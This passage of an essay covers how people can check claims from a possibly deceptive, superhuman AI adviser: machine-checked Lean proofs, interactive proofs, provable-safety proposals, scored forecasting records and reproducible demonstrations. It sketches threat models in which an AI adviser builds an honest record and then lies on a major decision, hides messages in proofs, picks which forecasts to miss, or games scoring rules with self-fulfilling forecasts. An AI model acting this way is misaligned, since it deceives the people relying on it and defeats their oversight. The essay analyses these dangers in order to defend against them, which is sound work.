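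The Lean manual recommends different precautions for honest and malicious authors, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they came from malicious ones. For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. The audience writes a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the claimant submits a file with the proof filled in. Comparator confirms that both files state the same theorem with the same definitions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It builds the claimant's file in an isolated environment so that hidden code cannot interfere with the checking. Its strictest mode also runs the proof through several independently written kernels, since any one of them may have bugs. This closely matches the verification rule, because the audience fixes both the claim and the check before seeing the proof.

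Mechanical checking sometimes requires a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's theorem on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and that Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with the machine. But the rule is that the claimant must not control the check, so an audience facing a less trustworthy claimant would have to find its own hardware.

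### Proof by questioning

Some true claims have no known proof short enough for a weak verifier to read, but the verifier may still be able to test them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses questions partly at random, and a much more powerful prover answers them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

The best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy for anyone who has the right relabelling, because the verifier can simply try it. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. Two graphs with 50 points each have about 3 × 10^64 possible relabellings, far too many to rule out one by one. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round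 this in 1986. Call the graphs G and H. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of that graph at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph that the verifier started from.
3. The verifier compares the answer with the coin and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, shuffling G and shuffling H produce every possible result with the same probabilities. The shuffled graph therefore contains no information about the coin flip, and even a prover with unlimited computing power has exactly a one-in-two chance of naming the right graph. Each round uses a new coin flip, so a cheating prover passes all k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which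 is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and one in a million for 20.

The verifier needs very little ability here, but it needs a private source of randomness, because a prover that could see or predict the coin flips would pass every time.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a verifier can settle a problem by this kind of questioning exactly when a computer with limited memory and unlimited time can solve it. The verifier's running time and the computer's memory may each grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems the verifier can settle and PSPACE is the class the computer can solve. An example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. A full winning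 strategy may be far too large to write down, but a modest computer can still check whether one exists by questioning a prover.

The method turns the claim into a series of equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the prover lies about one, checking a random point from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the lie. The prover can avoid immediate exposure only by lying about a simpler polynomial in the next round, and eventually the verifier reaches one it can compute itself. The theorem also shows that questioning a single prover cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, and it applies only to claims already stated mathematically.

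### Zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier that follows the rules of the graph protocol learns only that the graphs are different. It flipped the coins itself, so it could have written out the whole conversation, including the correct answers, without the prover. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if, when the claim is true, the verifier could have produced by itself something it cannot tell apart from the real conversation. In this simple version, a verifier that breaks the rules can learn more by sending a graph of its own and finding out which of the two it matches, but stronger versions prevent that. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also showed that, if secure encryption is possible, every claim with a short checkable proof has a zero-knowledge proof.

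The graph protocol is close to ideal for someone facing a superhuman persuader, because it conveys only the fact that the claim is true. In each round the prover sends one of two possible answers and fails if it sends the wrong one, so it cannot add a message of its own. Other zero-knowledge protocols give the prover more freedom. Cryptographers designed them to protect an honest prover's secrets from a curious verifier, and many require the prover to make random choices, in which a dishonest prover could hide a message. An ordinary proof also leaves room for a message, because the prover can choose among valid proofs.

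### AI-written proofs in 2026

Until recently, the main reason not to demand machine-checked proofs was the labour of writing them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard checked. Mathematicians had expected such a project to take years, but Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of the model finished it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof also completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems that served as a benchmark for the field.

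Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's theorem by then, so the check did little to change anyone's beliefs. The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a better test. In September 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to the equations that blow up in finite time, together with a proof in Lean. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there seems to be little doubt about the result, even though the version written for humans is mostly incomprehensible. Many mathematicians were angry with OpenAI at the time over how it had obtained the result and whom it had credited. They distrusted OpenAI and had not followed the argument, but they still accepted the claim, as the verification rule requires of an audience.

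Some mathematicians already hold themselves to a similar standard. Fortnow reports in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Tristan Buckmaster published three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems, and around 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours. The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A kernel would catch a sign error in a proof, so the pattern is encouraging. But it is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because three manuscripts picked at random would all lack code about one time in six.

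Two months earlier OpenAI had released ten other results, each with a Lean proof and each found for less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The omission makes it harder to estimate how good the model is, but it doesn't affect the ten theorems, because a valid proof is valid however many failures came before it. Proof is unusual in this respect. If a forecaster published ten correct predictions and hid a thousand wrong ones, the correct ones would be almost no evidence of forecasting skill.

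### The specification gap

Lean can confirm that someone has proved a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The difference between the formal statement and the claim people care about is called the specification gap. Suppose an AI system proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that statement. To show that its program sorts correctly, the system also has to prove that the output contains the same items as the input.

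Experts can make mistakes even in a one-line formal statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero. The statement is false because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. If a mistake makes a statement easier to prove than intended, no failed proof will reveal it.

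Anyone who knows Lean could spot the zero, but many important statements are far longer. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a slip in a definition usually makes a theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof would be much weaker evidence if the claimant had chosen the definitions to make an easy theorem look like a hard one.

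Even a visible gap between a paper and its code can mislead readers who don't check the code. In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems had Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet checked systematically whether the release's formal statements match its papers, though he has no reason to expect failures.

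This gap has practical consequences in software. In June 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) described how an AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved the new code correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a security test of this program, lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not know that anyone had verified the code, then told the agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs.

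It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested a block of nearly 2^64 bytes, the runtime added 24 to the number, which wrapped around to a tiny value. The runtime then allocated a block of that tiny size and wrote far more data than it could hold.

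Neither bug contradicted a theorem. The compression theorem covers data that the program has compressed itself, but an attacker sends files made in some other way. Taken alone, the theorem would even hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Still, the proofs were worth having, because the verified part withstood an attack that would probably have broken an ordinary compression library. But a program can have correct compression code and still be unsafe to run on files from strangers.

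### The lattice-cryptography results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with the theorems formalized in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems seem too hard even for quantum computers. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make them faster to use. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

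In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo writes that some news coverage described the result as cracking advanced encryption. He objects that formal correctness does not establish that the Lean code matches every published claim, or that anyone could carry out the attack. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic itself said there was no real-world risk to today's security.

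The theorem describes how the algorithm's running time grows, and it could be true whether or not the attack is practical. Ignoring less important factors, the running time is about n^(c log n), where n is the size of each structured component and c is a constant. The standards use n = 256, so with logarithms to base 2 the running time is 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, which ordinary computers have managed, but if c were 16, it would take 2^1024 steps, which no computer could ever complete.

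A panel of cryptographers, some of whom had received the results two weeks in advance, had to decide which case applies. They concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are already infeasible. The new algorithm's advantage also appears only as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security.

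The panel expects the attack to improve soon and sees the key question as whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards, at the highest security level each application can support. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations already using them to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is.

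None of this advice is a theorem. The cost estimate came from experts who used AI models to help optimise the attack, and the expected improvement is a forecast. Someone who applied the verification rule to every source could accept Anthropic's theorems but would have no view on whether their own messages were safe. If they applied it only to suspect sources, they could accept the panel's judgement as testimony, but they would then be relying on the panel's competence and independence, which the Lean proofs do not establish.

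### The hope of provable safety

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed controlling advanced AI by relying on the difference between finding proofs and checking them. However intelligent a system becomes, they argued, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They therefore wanted people to write precise safety requirements and AI systems to produce both the software and a proof that it meets them. AI systems would never write the proof-checker. Specially designed hardware would run only software with a valid proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

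They also argued that only proof would be enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that sequence. In their view, evidence of safety cannot replace proof, because an adversary can manufacture evidence.

When they wrote, the best AI provers could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath's collection, and verifying an operating system had taken humans what they called "gargantuan effort". They expected AI to make such work routine. The 11-day proof of Fermat's theorem and the verified compression program suggest they were right about the proofs.

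The main objection is that these proofs rest on unproved premises. A proof that a DNA machine is safe has to assume which sequences are dangerous in a living body, that the machine matches its blueprint, and that its sensors are accurate. The argument from finite states has the same weakness, since it applies to a mathematical model of the computer, and an attacker can use whatever the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe such an attack, in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door, and a proof about the chip's intended design would not rule that out. They list physical modelling, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the problems still to solve.

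Defenders of the approach reply that they don't need a theorem about the whole world. They can describe a class of attackers, set limits on how far the hardware may depart from its model, and prove that no attacker in that class can, for example, extract a cryptographic key. Trusted machines could then check designs and actions proposed by an untrusted AI. This aim is more modest than proving that the AI itself will behave well. Critics answer that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, and at least one prominent defender accepts that this could be a huge problem.

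The reply is convincing for software and for well-understood devices, where the premises are few and engineers can test them. It is much less convincing for a DNA machine, because nobody has a complete account of what makes a sequence dangerous. Even in cryptography, which Tegmark and Omohundro present as the model, security proofs typically rely on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Practical work on lattice encryption had largely treated structured lattices as no easier to attack than unstructured ones, but the November algorithm showed that they are easier to attack when the structures are very large.

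The politician's adviser could use a valid proof in the same way. It might offer a machine-checked proof that the aide opened a confidential file the night before it leaked, assuming that the office's access log is accurate and that nobody else knew the aide's password. The kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would show both assumptions. The politician would still have to check whether those assumptions are true, which includes finding out who keeps the log.

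## Forecasts and track records: when past accuracy earns belief

Nobody can prove that an aide will stay loyal, that a bill will pass or that a bridge will need repairs next winter. For claims like these, the verification rule relies on the claimant's scored record of forecasts. A good record supports a claim less strongly than a proof does. If a forecaster with a good record puts the chance of repairs at 80%, the politician should also put it at about 80% and expect such forecasts to be wrong one time in five.

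### Judging an expert without knowing the subject

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' own arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A superhuman persuader can make most of these unreliable. Goldman thinks a novice may learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every point and the other can't, but he warns that skilled debaters often seem better informed than they are. Agreement is weak evidence if everyone got the opinion from the same source. His examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour repeated by several people. The corroboration for the accusation against the aide was worthless for the same reason.

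Track records are a better guide, because time can turn an expert's claim into one that anybody can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is esoteric at first, because few people can follow the calculations behind it, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the eclipse happens. Someone who has seen an astronomer predict several eclipses correctly has good reason to believe the next forecast without understanding orbits.

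An expert's reputation is a poor substitute for a track record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how fundamentally respected analysts disagreed about the cold war. Tetlock then collected and scored experts' forecasts for about two decades, and found that the average expert did little better than chance. A Project Syndicate commentary describes the sceptics' view that the media would rather cater to popular prejudice than host a reasoned debate, so pundits who are often wrong may keep their platform, and the most famous experts could even be the least accurate.

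### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when they put the chance of rain at 70%. Anyone who knows how often it rains in a town can easily be calibrated by forecasting that percentage every day.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

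Suppose it rains on four of the first five days of a trip and on none of the next five.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain, days 1–5 | Chance of rain, days 6–10 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Ben | 80% | 0% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Cal | 100% | 0% | No | 0.10 |

Ana's forecasts are calibrated but hardly better than coin flips. Ben and Cal identified the same wet spell, and Cal did worse only because he claimed to be certain about it.

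The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome, the honest forecaster would expect 0.42 and the exaggerator 0.30, so people would learn to claim certainty.

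All this assumes that forecasters want a good average score. A contest that pays only the winner gives them a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe, since second place earns no more than last. Forecasters' scores are also comparable only if they answered the same questions, because anyone can get a perfect score of 0 by predicting that the sun will rise each day.

### How long a record has to be

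Suppose a scoring body tests forecasters on yes-or-no questions, with a pass mark that someone flipping a coin would reach only 5% of the time. If it wants a forecaster who is right 60% of the time to pass in four attempts out of five, the test needs about 150 questions. For a forecaster who is right 52% of the time, it needs about 3,900, which would take 75 years at one question a week, because an edge over chance that is one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many questions to detect.

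These figures apply only if the questions are independent. Forecasts for fifty states in the same election may all be right or wrong together, in which case they provide only about as much evidence as a few independent forecasts.

Selection can also make a track record misleading. If 1,024 people each call ten coin flips, on average one of them gets all ten right, and an audience that hears only from that person will be impressed. An AI service could create the same effect on purpose by telling half of its 1,024 users that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeating this with the half who saw a correct prediction. After ten rounds, one user has seen ten correct predictions. That user couldn't detect the trick from their own experience, but an outside body with the full list of predictions would see it at once.

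Stories about successful forecasters need the same caution. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a company founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Alexander believes the claim. A gambler with no skill would have at most a 1-in-57,000 chance of doing this, so the result is strong evidence of skill if the founder announced the attempt beforehand. The evidence is much weaker if tens of thousands of people were trying and everyone heard about the one who succeeded.

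Even an adviser with a perfect record may make more errors than the record suggests. An adviser that gets 1% of its answers wrong still has about a 5% chance of giving 300 correct answers in a row. So 300 correct answers in a row are barely enough to rule out a 1% error rate on a one-sided test at 95% confidence, and the more usual two-sided interval still includes rates up to 1.2%. At a 1% error rate, a politician who asks 20 questions a day would get a wrong answer about every five days. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

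### AI forecasters against the best humans

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone who placed near the top of the large forecasting tournaments Tetlock helped run. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In an earlier round, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model tested, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) later reported that their system, which searches the news and reconciles several forecasts of the same event, matched the superforecasters.

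In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute added that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

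Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It said that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also complained that the systems might just be copying the market prices that the benchmark shows forecasters for some questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

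Forecasters can earn a good score without any skill by copying the market price, so beating that price is a harder test. Dominus (2026) applied it to the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. If none of the 527 had an advantage over the market and each was tested at the 5% level, about 26 would pass by luck. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of them had beaten the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Both may still be good forecasters, since a market price already combines many people's opinions, but the result leaves open whether they add anything to it.

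Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site whose professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by wide margins. That lead has nearly disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the site's latest contest between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says such results are more like exhibition matches than a strict head-to-head test, although he works with an AI forecasting company and thinks the systems are now close to the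 best humans.

The Metaculus contest is probably the best guide, because its human forecasts are recent. On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best people now forecast about equally well. The politician could therefore find an AI forecaster with an independently scored record, which would have been hard two years ago.

### When the questions change

A track record is evidence about questions like the ones in it, and the politician's questions may be of a different kind. "Will another memo leak before June?" is an ordinary forecasting question, but "If I dismiss the aide, will the leaks stop?" is conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still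 behind superforecasters on such questions.

Causal questions are harder still. The leaks might stop after the dismissal because the investigation frightened the real culprit. The forecast would then be right, but the dismissal would still be a mistake. Scoring a causal forecast seems to require seeing what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can do in real life. The institute is getting round this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and compare the outcomes.

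Skill at forecasting in one field doesn't always carry over to another, and AI is the clearest recent example. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders, who have an interest in exaggerating, were only slightly too optimistic.

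Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI systems reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came less than two years after the survey. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a problem of that rank by the end of the year.

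This doesn't show that superforecasters have no skill. Events with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20, and most of these questions depended on the speed of AI progress, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than there were questions. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. But someone who believed only the people with the best scores would have ended up with less accurate beliefs about AI than someone who listened to the companies and discounted their claims a little. Todd suggests that the right discount was to read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Trusting a good forecaster on moral questions is an even bigger leap.

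Records also go out of date as the forecaster changes. An AI developer may replace its model every few months, and the new version may have little in common with the old one, even if it keeps the name. A person's incentives can change too. Someone gains nothing by being wrong in a forecasting tournament, but may gain a great deal by being wrong when a ministry hires them to assess a project their friends are building.

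A record of 30-year forecasts takes at least 30 years to build, so there is very little evidence about how well people forecast over decades. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So long-range skill may exist in some subjects, but a good score in one is a poor reason to expect skill in another.

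AI might offer a faster way to build a track record for long-range forecasts. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests training capable models only on old data and asking them to forecast events that have since happened. A model whose data ended in 1990 could produce a scored record of 30-year forecasts in an afternoon. The developer would have to keep all information about later events out of the training data. Even then, the record would show only how predictable the years after 1990 were, which may not help much in judging forecasts about the years after 2026.

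### How people respond to a record

Scores are useful only if people act on them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers chose which answer the adviser would argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

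| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the right answers? | Adviser right 4 times | Right twice | Wrong 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

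The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question that the student had been unsure about. Students who saw the right answer after each conversation relied less on an adviser that kept getting things wrong. Students who didn't see the answers were just as likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times.

In the third experiment, the fifth question that each of the 420 students discussed was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had a perfect record, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The record also mattered for students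 who saw only a line stating the supposed answer, with no conversation, but far fewer of them switched.

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant, and all of them received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive on the last question but made no significant difference for human advisers. The human advisers were not experts, however. Researchers told them which answer to defend, and even when it was the right one, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the AI's. People may have seen no reason to credit such advisers for being right.

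Trust was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when people saw mistakes, though the researchers had expected it to grow as an adviser proved itself. It also fell too little. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had been wrong all four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice on the last question. The students also couldn't tell whether the adviser was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

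The students earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in one session, so people with more at stake might be more careful. But the results support the part of the rule that requires someone else to do the scoring. Most users of an AI adviser are never shown the correct answers, and the politician who remembers its good advice is in a situation closer to the condition without feedback.

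### Accurate until it matters

Students in the third experiment who received feedback did worse with the reliable adviser than with the unreliable one, because the researchers had the reliable adviser give four honest answers and then lie. An AI system with its own aims could also give honest answers before lying.

Suppose the politician thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is honest and a 10% chance that it will be honest only until a lie is worth telling. Both kinds of adviser would have the same record so far, so the chance of eventual betrayal stays at 10% whether the adviser has made ten correct forecasts or ten thousand. The record does show that the adviser is competent, which makes a betrayal more dangerous.

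The economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who may be an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth while little is at stake, in order to be believed later, and lie when enough is at stake. A good record therefore gives some protection on small matters, where the adviser would lose more in future influence than it could gain from a lie, but it gives the least protection on the largest decisions.

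The adviser also loses influence only if someone discovers the lie. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the politician has no particular reason to doubt the accusation more than the adviser's other surprising claims, many of which turned out to be true. If nobody finds out whether the aide was disloyal, the accusation never counts against the adviser's record, which stays perfect.

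A lie may barely affect a forecaster's track record, even when someone scores it. In a list of 300 forecasts, one that is as wrong as possible adds at most 0.0033 to the average Brier score. Calibration can hide more lies, because a calibrated forecaster who says 90% a hundred times will be wrong about ten times. An adviser that secretly knew all hundred answers could choose which ten to get wrong and still look perfectly calibrated.

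The politician can make this harder by looking separately at forecasts where the adviser stood to gain from a particular answer, as with the list of rejected claims. Mixing in questions whose answers the politician already knows would help too, as long as the adviser can't recognise them. But very large decisions are rare, so nobody is likely to collect 150 of them, and an adviser waiting for one particular decision would pass every test before it.

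### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also come true because someone made it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and his example was a financially sound bank that fails because people believe it will. Similarly, if the adviser forecasts that the aide will resign within three months, the politician may stop inviting the aide to meetings, and the aide may then resign. The adviser would score well without having seen the confidential memos.

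Proper scoring rules fail when a forecast affects the event it predicts, because the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that it doesn't. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a famous forecaster publishes a figure of 5%. If the forecaster publishes 99% instead, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95) for the first and only 0.0099 (0.99 × 0.01) for the second, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 99% and cause the bank run.

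A warning can prevent the event it forecasts, which makes the forecast look wrong. If an adviser puts the chance of a bridge failure at 80% and a politician has the bridge repaired, the bridge stands and the adviser scores badly. A scoring system that ignored this would favour advisers whose warnings nobody acts on.

Goldman's eclipses avoid both problems, since a forecast can't affect an eclipse. The nearest equivalent in human affairs is a sealed forecast, which the forecaster gives to the scoring body and nobody else reads until the question has resolved. A sealed forecast can't influence the politician or the aide, though the forecaster could still bring about the event by other means or tamper with the resolution. It also can't help with the decision it concerns. A politician could use sealed forecasts to build up the adviser's record and then start reading new ones, but the new forecasts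 could affect what happens, and the record would include no forecasts of that kind.

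## Reproducible demonstrations: seeing it done, and done again

Some claims are about things that can happen today, so an audience can judge them without a forecaster's record. A company that claims its catalyst doubles a reaction's yield can run the reaction in front of people, then let them run it themselves. A reproducible demonstration is a result that other people get when they follow a stated procedure, whether or not the claimant is there.

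This works only for general claims, because nobody can rerun the night the aide supposedly leaked a memo. But demonstrations could help with plenty of the adviser's other advice, such as which concrete to use for the state's bridges.

### Three grades of demonstration

| What happens | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the reaction while the audience watches | An empty boast, or one observer misreading the scales | Staging and trickery |
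| The audience runs the reaction with the company's catalyst | Sleight of hand or a rigged room | Doctored materials |
| Another laboratory makes the catalyst from a written recipe and runs the reaction | Doctored materials, or a fault in the company's laboratory | Mistakes in the recipe itself, such as a bad way of measuring yield |

The first grade offers little protection against a skilled deceiver, such as a stage conjuror. Several hundred people watch the conjuror saw an assistant in half, the show comes out the same every night, and everyone in the audience could honestly swear to what they saw. Having many witnesses normally protects against mistakes because different people make different mistakes. If two witnesses are each wrong one time in ten, independently, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But the conjuror's illusion works from every seat, so the witnesses all make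 the same mistake, and the thousandth adds almost nothing to the first witness's testimony.

Letting the audience set the conditions helps, but less than it seems to, because conjurors are good at making people think they chose a card freely. An audience facing a superhuman persuader should probably treat a watched demonstration as one more argument, unless people can check the result without trusting anything they saw. For example, if they bring a 500-digit number and the claimant gives them two factors, they can check the answer by multiplying the factors at home.

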